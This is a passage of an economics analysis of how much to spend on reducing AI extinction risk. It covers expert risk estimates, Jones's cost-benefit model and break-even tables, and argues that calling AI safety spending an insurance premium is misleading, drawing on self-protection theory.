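The best budget now depends heavily on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%, and experts' estimates cover that whole range. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5%, or 10% on one wording of the question. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% (quoted in Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind believes there is at least a 10% chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more.

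Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

These estimates can't be used directly in the model. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 0.5% in the next decade, which is too small to justify any spending under the corrected baseline, while Hubinger's figure would justify spending about 16% of output. The survey also covered permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive but lose control of their future, a loss that the value of a statistical life doesn't measure. Forecasters presumably expect some safety work to happen, so δ₀, the risk without any, should be higher than their forecasts.

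The larger complaint, made by Shendruk, is that a figure like 10% sounds scientific but rests on no data. The best-known estimates may also be unrepresentative. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) thought a few powerful voices were dominating a public debate that favours extreme promises and threats, so for *What are AI researchers worried about?* they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers.

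Jones told Gilson that nobody has to believe in a 90% risk before acting, and that even 1% would justify large measures. On the corrected figures, 1% is enough only with cheap prevention or some concern for later generations. A government that can't choose between the estimates can use their average, because the benefit of removing a given share of the risk is proportional to the risk. If it thought 0.5% and 10% equally likely, the average would be 5.25% and the best budget close to 9% of output. The high estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, so the budget depends heavily on whether a figure like Hubinger's deserves any weight.

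### What the money would buy

Researchers know even less about the returns to safety spending. No one has measured how much a billion dollars of research lowers the chance of extinction, or tested whether spending a year's output would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. In his slides, Jones calls the analysis incomplete until someone can say how effective prevention is. In the meantime, he tries every value of ξ from 0 to 99%. This is a sensible way to learn how much the answer depends on effectiveness, but it doesn't establish which value a government should use.

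Later work is more detailed but has the same gap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between improving its models, safety research and serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. These would be excellent returns, but they depend on the values Gan chose for the model. Even if an experiment showed that a safety technique makes dangerous failures rarer in current models, someone would still have to estimate how much that reduces the later risk of extinction.

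The value of a statistical life is also a doubtful guide here because it applies to small changes in risk. At $10 million per life, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people own. Jones partly allows for this, since the (1 − x)² in his condition makes each further dollar harder to give up. He also reports results for lives worth half as much. People who pay for a safer car expect their children and friends to outlive them if they crash. They might pay more to prevent extinction, which would also kill everyone they know, and neither adjustment accounts for this.

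There is also a limit to how fast anyone can spend the money well. One per cent of US output is about $310 billion a year. At $1 million per researcher, including computing power, that would employ 310,000 people, most of whom would first have to learn the field. Choosing the projects also takes staff. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of philanthropic funders, lists 11 organisations with about 110 full-time staff in total. The OpenAI Foundation has two people on this work and may give away $250 million this year. In Jones's model, spending starts at its full rate, so the model leaves out the waste that a sudden increase would cause.

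Two kinds of spending avoid this bottleneck. A company can reassign computing power much faster than a university can train researchers, which is one attraction of the transfers that Gan studies. A government could also slow AI development, an option Jones lists. Delay would sacrifice the output AI would have produced, but it needs no grants or new staff. Much of the 4% that Americans gave up during the pandemic was also lost output. A prevention budget of several per cent of output is realistic only if most of it is output lost to delay.

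### What the world spends now

The funders in the bulletin gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the list counts some grants twice. It also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work. Still, funding has grown greatly since 2017, when the whole field received about $9 million, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

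The sum is tiny next to private investment in AI in the United States, which came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Even if companies and governments brought total safety spending to ten times the philanthropic figure, it would equal about 6% of that investment and 0.06% of US output.

Testing whether such budgets are worthwhile does not require Jones's risk curve. The table shows the smallest fall in risk that would justify each budget, calculated by dividing its cost per American over ten years by $10 million.

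| Spending a year, for ten years | Share of US output | Total cost per American | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion (philanthropy in 2026) | 0.006% | $50 | 0.0005 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | $2,800 | 0.03 points |
| $310 billion | 1% | $8,600 | 0.09 points |
| $2.5 trillion (average of Jones's simulations) | 8.1% | $70,000 | 0.7 points |
| $4.9 trillion (Jones's baseline) | 15.8% | $136,000 | 1.4 points |

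The last budget could not repay its cost against a 1% risk even if it eliminated the risk. Jones calls the $100 billion in the second row straightforward to justify, but to break even it would have to lower a 1% risk to 0.97%. His baseline curve implies a fall to only 0.99%, so the money would have to be about two and a half times as effective as he assumes. That is quite possible, since the first projects in a neglected field are often the best, though this is a guess because nobody has measured the returns.

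Present spending is much easier to justify, because it is worthwhile if it lowers a 1% risk to 0.9995%. Only someone who thought safety research very ineffective, or the risk very small, would doubt that the next billion dollars could do that. The case for spending several times more than now is therefore much stronger than the case for spending any particular share of national output.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that a government acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even using the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger. They compare this with safety spending of close to 0% of world output and conclude that underinvestment is colossal. But their calculation assumes that the spending would make a good outcome certain. The 10% is therefore a ceiling,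 like the $100,000, and the gap between it and actual spending doesn't measure underinvestment.

### Why too few people pay

In a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh gave reasons to expect too little prevention. Human survival is a global public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay, so each country can leave the cost to others.

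Suppose a $1 trillion programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $350 billion to the United States. The country produces about a quarter of world output, so if people elsewhere value their safety in proportion to income, the programme is worth about $1.4 trillion to the world. A US government that counted only the benefit to Americans would turn it down. A developer worth $1 trillion would value the programme at $100 million if it considered only its owners' money.

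Most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival may not have been born yet. As Leigh points out, they can't vote, sue or offer to pay, so their interests count only as far as living people choose to count them. How much they should count is a moral question. On what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. On the total view, every worthwhile life that extinction prevents adds to the loss. Leigh leans towards the total view. Someone who takes the person-affecting view should use Jones's figures that exclude future generations. On the corrected baseline, that means spending nothing against a 1% risk.

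Anyone who counts future people also has to decide whether to discount them. Economists commonly value money less the later it arrives, at rates of 3% to 5% a year. Leigh shows that if they discounted lives at 5%, one person today would be worth more than 8 billion people 500 years from now. Few people would accept that, but a rate close to zero lets the distant future outweigh everything else in the budget.

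Leigh adds that a company can sell a more capable model, whereas much of the benefit of a new safety technique goes to its rivals and the public. Politicians have a similar problem, because voters notice a well-handled crisis but rarely notice one that was prevented. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders said the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

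Jones described the race to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing, and that the rivals who would overtake it may be less safe. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research. But a tax in one country might move data centres abroad, so Jones also looks to international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

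### More than one catastrophe

A government has to prepare for pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that judging each programme separately and funding all those worth more than they cost fails when the programmes are large.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike later unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and later. Utility in each period is −1/c, where c is consumption, so numbers closer to zero are better.

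| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either catastrophe, so each programme passes the usual test at a cost of 35%. But they should buy only one, because paying for it leaves them poorer, and they would then give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs.

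Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, which has three catastrophes, the best plan is to prevent the two lesser ones and accept the risk of the worst, even though preventing the worst would be best if people could prevent only one.

None of this matters much for small programmes. A government can judge an AI safety budget of 0.3% of output on its own merits, unless it has many other programmes of similar size. A budget of 16% would change how much the country could afford to spend on vaccines or arms control, and how great a sacrifice that spending would be.

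Other dangers also change the value of preventing an AI disaster. In the two-catastrophe example, people would give up 33% to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% when they face both, because a poorer future makes each remaining dollar more valuable. Another risk of extinction has the opposite effect, since there is less to gain from surviving AI if an engineered virus is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. Jones notes that his model can include such risks through β and that small ones would hardly change the result. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Leigh cites, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, with about 10 percentage points of that coming from AI. The other 7 points or so would lower the value of surviving AI by no more than about 7%.

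Some programmes also protect against several dangers at once. Leigh's proposals against engineered pandemics include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder a terrorist whether or not an AI model had helped design the pathogen. A government that divided its budget by type of catastrophe could undervalue such a measure, because each department would see only part of the benefit.

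## Judging the claim that AI safety spending is an insurance premium

People who want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes often compare the money to an insurance premium. The comparison is best known from climate economics. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman used to ask what would happen if a powerful hurricane hit Boston, where, unlike in Florida, nobody had planned for one. This question led him to treat climate change as an insurance problem, according to Insurance Journal's *It’s Right to Worry About Nightmare Climate Scenarios* (2021). Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, wrote that the main reason to hold down greenhouse gases in his examples was "to insure against high-temperature catastrophic climate risks". Wagner and Weitzman (2016), in *911*, a chapter of their book *Climate Shock*, asked: "We insure our lives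 against an uncertain future--why not our planet?"

Andrew Leigh brought the comparison into the AI debate in his lecture on human extinction, which the Australian Treasury published. He said insurance against catastrophe is valuable even though it costs money immediately and "its payoff may never arrive in visible form". He added that people insure against car accidents, illness and burglary, while societies facing extinction "still rely too heavily on luck".

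The comparison is persuasive because AI safety spending, like an insurance premium, is a modest, certain cost that protects people from a small chance of ruin. Leigh puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. If every fire destroyed the house, the fair premium for a $300,000 house would be $1,000 a year. About nine in ten owners would pay $30,000 over 30 years without making a claim, but few would regret it, because a fire could have ruined them. Likewise, if no AI catastrophe happens, that will not prove that people wasted the money they spent on safety.

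This last point is true of both insurance and prevention, since people have to choose a precaution before they know whether they will need it. But a premium has other features, and we can ask four questions to test whether safety spending shares them.

1. Does the payment bring the buyer money if the loss occurs?
2. Does the right amount depend on the size of the risk, or on how far the spending lowers it?
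3. Has anyone promised anything if the loss occurs?
4. Does the benefit go to the buyer, or to everyone?

### Money and promises after a loss

A fire policy pays its owner after a fire, and the owner can sue an insurer that refuses. Safety research provides no such right to payment. If a developer spends $1 billion on testing a model and the model causes a disaster anyway, nobody owes the developer any money. Weitzman conceded this point about cutting emissions in a footnote, writing that it is "not exactly" insurance in the traditional sense because it makes a catastrophe less likely but does not compensate for the damage afterwards.

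Some safety spending does help after a loss. Manual controls for a power grid, for example, leave people better off in a blackout, much as an insurance payout would, although nobody has promised that the controls will work.

When the possible loss is money, prevention is equivalent to a bad insurance policy, one that often fails to pay. Suppose the warehouse owner could spend $5,000 on wiring that halves a 2% chance of losing $1 million, or spend the same $5,000 on full cover from an insurer that pays only half of its claims, chosen at random. Either way, the owner would have a 99% chance of losing only $5,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,005,000. Someone who thinks of prevention as an ordinary insurance policy will therefore expect too much protection from it. If the loss is extinction, no policy is equivalent to prevention, because a payout would be useless.

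Someone buying prevention needs evidence that the measure works, whereas an insurance buyer needs to know whether the insurer will be able to pay claims. Calling spending on prevention a premium can make that evidence seem unnecessary.

### What the right amount depends on

UnHerd's *Why we need to remember Martin Weitzman* gives a popular version of the comparison, in which people decide what to spend on home insurance based on how ruinous a fire would be, not how likely it is. This is wrong even for houses, since the fair premium would fall from $1,000 to $100 if the chance of a fire fell from 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000.

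The right amount of prevention depends on how far the spending lowers the risk. A 10% risk that no spending can change justifies no prevention. But spending $1 billion to cut a risk from 0.1% to 0.05% is worthwhile if the loss would exceed $2 trillion, because 0.05% of $2 trillion is $1 billion. The table compares the two amounts for a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

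| Risk without the programme | Risk with it | Fair premium for full cover | Most the programme is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $1 trillion | $0 |
| 10% | 9% | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.1% | 0% | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Prevention is worth as much as the fair premium to this person only if the programme removes the whole risk. Otherwise it is worth less, and a programme that doesn't reduce the risk at all is worth nothing, however large the risk is.

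Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the same point in a formula when he commented on Jones's model at a 2025 conference. According to Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the best spending per person satisfies

spending = s × remaining risk × value of a statistical life

where s is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a remaining risk of 1% and a value of $10 million, the last two terms multiply to $100,000. If s is 0.1, people should spend $10,000 each over the whole period of danger. If s is zero, they should spend nothing.

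Weitzman called his subject insurance, but he calculated the value of making a catastrophe less likely. In a lecture, Weitzman (2011) very tentatively treated warming of 10°C as the death of the planet and valued a statistical life at 200 years of income. He then calculated how much income people would give up to keep greenhouse gases at their pre-industrial level. If extreme warming is fairly likely, they would give up 6.4 years of income to avoid a rise to 700 parts per million and 1.7 years to avoid a rise to 500. Stopping at 500 instead of 700 is therefore worth 4.7 years of income, because it lowers the chance of 10°C warming from about 3.2% to 0.8%.

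If extreme warming is much less likely, the same cut is worth only about 0.16 years. Both sets of figures fit the probability curves in his 2010 paper, which give the same 15% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubles and differ only at the extremes, where there is little evidence. Someone pricing AI safety has the same difficulty estimating the probability of catastrophe, and also has to guess how well the spending works.

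One response to such uncertainty, which Lashkari raises, is to plan for the most pessimistic estimate. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It can discourage prevention, even though it sounds cautious. Suppose one group of experts thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1% and that a programme would halve it, while another thinks the risk is 10% and that nothing can change it. A government that planned only for the worst estimate would follow the second group and spend nothing on prevention.

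### Who gets the benefit

A country that spends nothing on AI safety still benefits if other countries prevent a worldwide disaster, whereas a household that doesn't buy fire insurance gets no payout.

A buyer is right to refuse insurance that costs more than it is worth to them. If the United States reasoned this way, it would turn down the $1 trillion programme in the earlier example, which is worth about $350 billion to Americans but $1.4 trillion to the world. Leigh avoids this mistake by also describing human survival as a global public good.

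Safety spending on smaller risks can be more like a private purchase of insurance. A company that isolates an AI agent from its payroll system, for example, gets most of the benefit itself.

### Why cautious people may prevent less

*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, working paper 1984, journal version 1985) showed that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance but not necessarily more on self-protection. The comparison with an insurance premium is therefore also misleading in suggesting that anyone cautious enough to buy insurance should want more prevention.

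An example Peter uses helps explain why. A person has $200,000 and a 65% chance of losing $100,000. A preventive measure would lower the chance to 35%, which saves $30,000 on average. For comparison, suppose a self-insurance measure would leave the chance at 65% but reduce the loss by $46,000, which saves almost the same amount on average. The table shows the most that four people with different utility functions of wealth, w, would pay for each measure. Each person is more risk-averse than the one above.

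| Utility function | Self-insurance | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|
| w (risk-neutral) | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| √w | $33,000 | $29,000 |
| log w | $35,000 | $27,000 |
| −1/w | $39,000 | $23,000 |

Someone who pays $30,000 for prevention and suffers the loss anyway ends up with $70,000 instead of $100,000. Prevention makes the worst outcome less likely but also makes it worse, and more risk-averse people mind the worse outcome more. A person who cared only about the worst possible outcome would pay nothing for prevention.

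The general result comes from the condition for the best level of spending in the Ehrlich–Becker model:

−p′(e)[U(G) − U(B)] = (1 − p)U′(G) + pU′(B)

Suppose this describes one person's best choice, and a second person has a more risk-averse utility function V. Rescaling V does not change the second person's choices, so we can make V equal U at both G and B. The last dollar of prevention then has the same benefit for both people. But V curves more between those two points, so it is flatter than U at G and steeper at B. The second person minds losing a dollar less in the good state and more in the bad one. The last dollar costs the second person less than the first by

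(1 − p)[U′(G) − V′(G)] + p[U′(B) − V′(B)]

The first term is positive and the second is negative. If their sum is positive, the more risk-averse person spends more on prevention, and if it is negative, that person spends less. This assumes that expected utility has a single peak.

### Probability thresholds and prudence

When the probability p is small, the negative term has little weight. In 1999, Bruno Jullien, Bernard Salanié and François Salanié used this fact to show that a more risk-averse person spends more on prevention if and only if the chance of loss that the less risk-averse person would accept is below some threshold. Peter notes that this rule is hard to test because the threshold depends on both people's utility functions.

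Even a rare catastrophe may be too likely for the rule to favour prevention, because the threshold can be very low if the loss would leave people close to ruin. Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of losing $95,000, and a measure would halve that chance. A risk-neutral person would pay up to $475 for it. A person with utility −1/w would pay up to about $2,100, but one with the far more risk-averse utility −1/w⁹ would pay only about $370. Willingness to pay rises with risk aversion and then falls, because paying for the measure would leave the person with less than $5,000 if the loss still happened, and the most risk-averse person cares most about avoiding that.

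Risk aversion does not fully explain why people refuse prevention in Peter's example. At a price of $30,000, the measure changes neither the person's average wealth nor its variance. Without it, the person will probably lose the $100,000 but might lose nothing. With it, the person will probably avoid the loss but might end up with only $70,000. Preferring the first pattern to the second is called downside risk aversion. Economists also call it prudence, because people who have it save more when their future income becomes less certain. It means that the third derivative of utility is positive, as it is for the three risk-averse functions in the table. A person with a quadratic utility function is risk-averse but not prudent, and would be indifferent to paying the $30,000.

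In 2005, Louis Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier separated the effects of risk aversion and prudence by comparing how much other people and a risk-neutral person would spend on prevention. If the risk-neutral person's best choice leaves a 50% chance of loss, every prudent person spends less. If it leaves a smaller chance, risk aversion raises spending and prudence lowers it, so whether someone spends more or less than the risk-neutral person depends on which effect is stronger.

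George Sweeney and Randolph Beard proved in 1992 that, for any two people, each would spend more than the other on some preventive measure. Uncertainty about whether a measure works, which is common in AI safety, makes the effect of risk aversion even harder to predict.

People usually pay for prevention some time before the danger arrives, but the payment can still make the bad state worse. Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, found that the threshold returns once people can choose how much to save. Someone who pays this year has less to save, and so has less to live on if the loss happens next year. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, describes clean results in this field as "notoriously difficult" to derive.

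### When the bad state is extinction

All these complications come from U′(B), the value of an extra dollar in the bad state. After extinction an extra dollar is worth nothing, as in the extreme case of Cook and Graham's theory. Utility is then some constant D whatever people have spent, so expected utility is

(1 − p(e))U(G) + p(e)D

and the condition for the best level of spending becomes

−p′(e)[U(G) − D] = (1 − p)U′(G)

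The term pU′(B) drops out because paying for prevention cannot make extinction any worse, so the expense matters only if people survive.

Dividing both sides by U′(G) gives

−p′(e) × [U(G) − D]/U′(G) = 1 − p

The fraction is the value of survival in dollars. To compare two people, we have to decide how bad each of them thinks extinction is. Suppose both consider it exactly as bad as surviving with some very low wealth z, so that D is U(z) for one and V(z) for the other. Since V is more curved, its average slope between z and G is higher relative to its slope at G. That means

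[V(G) − V(z)]/V′(G) > [U(G) − U(z)]/U′(G)

The more risk-averse person would therefore pay more to survive, and spends more on prevention whether the probability of catastrophe is high or low. The two spend the same only if prevention is so ineffective that neither buys any.

The proof also needs diminishing returns to prevention. With them, expected utility has a single peak, which the general model could not guarantee. Expected utility minus D is the chance of survival multiplied by the gain from surviving. As spending grows, each extra dollar raises the chance of survival by a smaller percentage and reduces the gain from surviving by a larger percentage, so once the product starts to fall, it keeps falling.

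Suppose the four people in Peter's example have no heirs, think death is as bad as living with $20,000, and face a 65% chance of death instead of a 65% chance of losing $100,000. To lower the chance of death to 35%, the risk-neutral person would pay about $83,000, and the others would pay $106,000, $131,000 and $161,000. This reverses their order for the financial loss.

Lashkari points out that some catastrophes people call existential, such as an extreme concentration of political power, might not kill anyone. People living under a permanent dictatorship would still need money, so U′(B) would not be zero and greater risk aversion could again reduce prevention.

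### What research on mortality risk adds

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, studied the same problem for one person's death. In their simplest case, the person does not care what happens to their wealth after death and considers death as bad as living with nothing. Greater risk aversion then raises both the value of a statistical life and the amount the person would pay to remove the whole risk, which agrees with the derivation above. They write in one summary sentence of their draft that the value of a statistical life falls, but this contradicts their algebra and conclusion.

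They call the effect of risk aversion on the value of partial risk reductions ambiguous, which seems to contradict this. But they calculate the value of a partial reduction by subtracting one payment for complete safety from another. Take a person with $200,000 whose chance of death could fall from 80% to 70%. By their method, the reduction is worth $20,000 to a risk-neutral person and only $10,000 to one with square-root utility. But if each were paying for this reduction alone, the more risk-averse person would again pay more, about $111,000 compared with $67,000.

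The published version of the study is more cautious. In *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt conclude that risk aversion raises the value of a statistical life in one definable case, but that its effect is ambiguous under many plausible assumptions. One reason is that a parent who pays for safety and dies anyway leaves less to the children, so prevention again makes the bad state worse. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt trace the ambiguity to this effect in *The Value of Risk Reduction*. This reason does not apply to extinction, which would leave no heirs.

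The derivation assumed that both people consider extinction as bad as falling to the same low level of wealth, z. Nobody can observe z, but economists can observe what people pay for small cuts in risk. Suppose three people each have $2 million and value a statistical life at $10 million for very small risks. To remove a 10% risk of death, a risk-neutral person would pay $1 million, a person with logarithmic utility about $790,000, and a person with utility −1/w about $670,000. All three value small cuts in risk equally, but the more risk-averse people pay less to remove the large risk because giving up a large sum hurts them more.

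This second comparison is closer to what governments do, since they start from a measured value of a statistical life. Jones's model does the same. With the correction to his costs and a 10% starting risk, doubling his measure of risk aversion lowers the best budget from 15.8% to 12.9% of annual output.

The extinction result therefore supports only part of the comparison with insurance. It removes Dionne and Eeckhoudt's reason for thinking that a cautious society might spend less on prevention, but it does not justify adding a margin for caution to a budget that already uses a measured value of life. Risk aversion is the only reason to pay more than the fair premium for insurance, whereas prevention can be worthwhile even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Ehrlich and Becker suspected this, writing that the incentive to self-protect is "not so dependent on attitudes toward risk" (quoted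 in Peter).

### Extra value for payoffs in bad times

A more sophisticated version of the insurance argument comes from finance. Investors pay extra for an asset that does well when everything else does badly, because an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. Some climate economists similarly argue that emissions cuts are worth more than their average benefit suggests if they do the most good in futures where warming has made people poor.

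The insurance argument is disputed even for climate change. In 2018 Simon Dietz, Christian Gollier and Louise Kessler estimated that, over the next century, cutting emissions would usually do more good in richer futures. Faster growth produces more emissions, and those emissions do more damage in a larger economy.

The insurance reasoning is sound, however, for disasters that would leave people alive but poor. Suppose utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, and a disaster would halve everyone's consumption. During the disaster, a dollar's worth of stored food would be worth four times as much as a dollar in normal times. Preventing the disaster also deserves extra value, but less. If the disaster is already unlikely, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth about 1% of consumption, twice the consumption it saves on average.

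*Critique of Marty Weitzman on uncertainty* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses a related argument to defend Weitzman against the common criticism that a high discount rate makes distant dangers unimportant. According to the post, a higher discount rate comes with greater risk aversion in many plausible models, which makes those dangers matter again.

Suppose people in the future have a 99% chance of being four times as rich as people are now and a 1% chance of disaster. The table shows what a guaranteed dollar for each of them is worth today, ignoring impatience. In one case the disaster leaves people with a tenth of present consumption, and in the other it leaves nobody alive.

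| Disaster (1% chance) | Utility log c | Utility −1/c (more risk-averse) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls to a tenth | 35 cents | $1.06 |
| Nobody is alive | 25 cents | 6 cents |

Greater risk aversion triples the value of the future dollar if the catastrophe leaves survivors, because the dollar would do so much good for people near starvation. If there are no survivors, greater risk aversion cuts the value to 6 cents, because the only people who could use the dollar are rich. Leigh's formula for social welfare leads to the same conclusion. It multiplies utility at each date by a term that is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction, so anything that arrives after extinction adds nothing.

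The argument is thus strongest just short of extinction and fails at extinction itself. With utility −1/c, a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much as usual to someone living on 1% of normal consumption, but it is worth nothing if everyone is dead. A programme that prevents extinction therefore lacks the extra value that a food stockpile has from being useful in bad times.

Spending to prevent an AI catastrophe brings its benefits in the good state, where people survive, by making that state more likely. Those people might be unusually rich, since AI could also make the economy grow. In Jones's model, being four times as rich would make a year of life only about a sixth more valuable. Nearly all the value of prevention comes from people being alive, which the value of a statistical life already measures.

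### What a careful speaker could say instead

The word "premium" does little harm if the speaker also says how much the money would lower the risk, as Weitzman did. Without that figure, the word encourages people to base the budget on how frightening the risk is.

AI safety spending is more like building a dike than paying an insurance premium. A dike costs money whether or not a flood comes, and its value depends on how much it reduces the chance of a flood. It protects everyone behind it, including those who did not help pay for it, but it provides no compensation if it breaks.

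The case for AI safety spending does not depend on the insurance comparison. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to support doing more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Jones, who told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", also reasons from how much the spending would reduce the risk and the value of the lives it would save.

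The wording should depend on what the money buys.

| Spending | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| Liability cover for a developer | "We pay this premium, and the insurer owes up to $300 million if our system causes a covered loss." |
| Manual controls for a power grid | "This would not prevent a failure, but it would shorten the blackout." |
| Safety research and testing | "We estimate that this $1 billion programme would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. That is worth the cost if the disaster would do more than $2 trillion of damage." |

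Often nobody can estimate how far a programme would lower the risk, but its advocates can still state the smallest reduction that would justify the cost. If the value of a life is proportional to income, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth about $210 trillion to the world's population, so a $1 billion programme has to lower the probability of extinction by only about one in 21 million. An honest appeal for the money could be: "We don't know how much this research would reduce the risk of extinction, and if we survive, we may never find out whether we needed it. It is worth $1 billion if it reduces the risk by at least one in 21 million, and we think it would, for these reasons."
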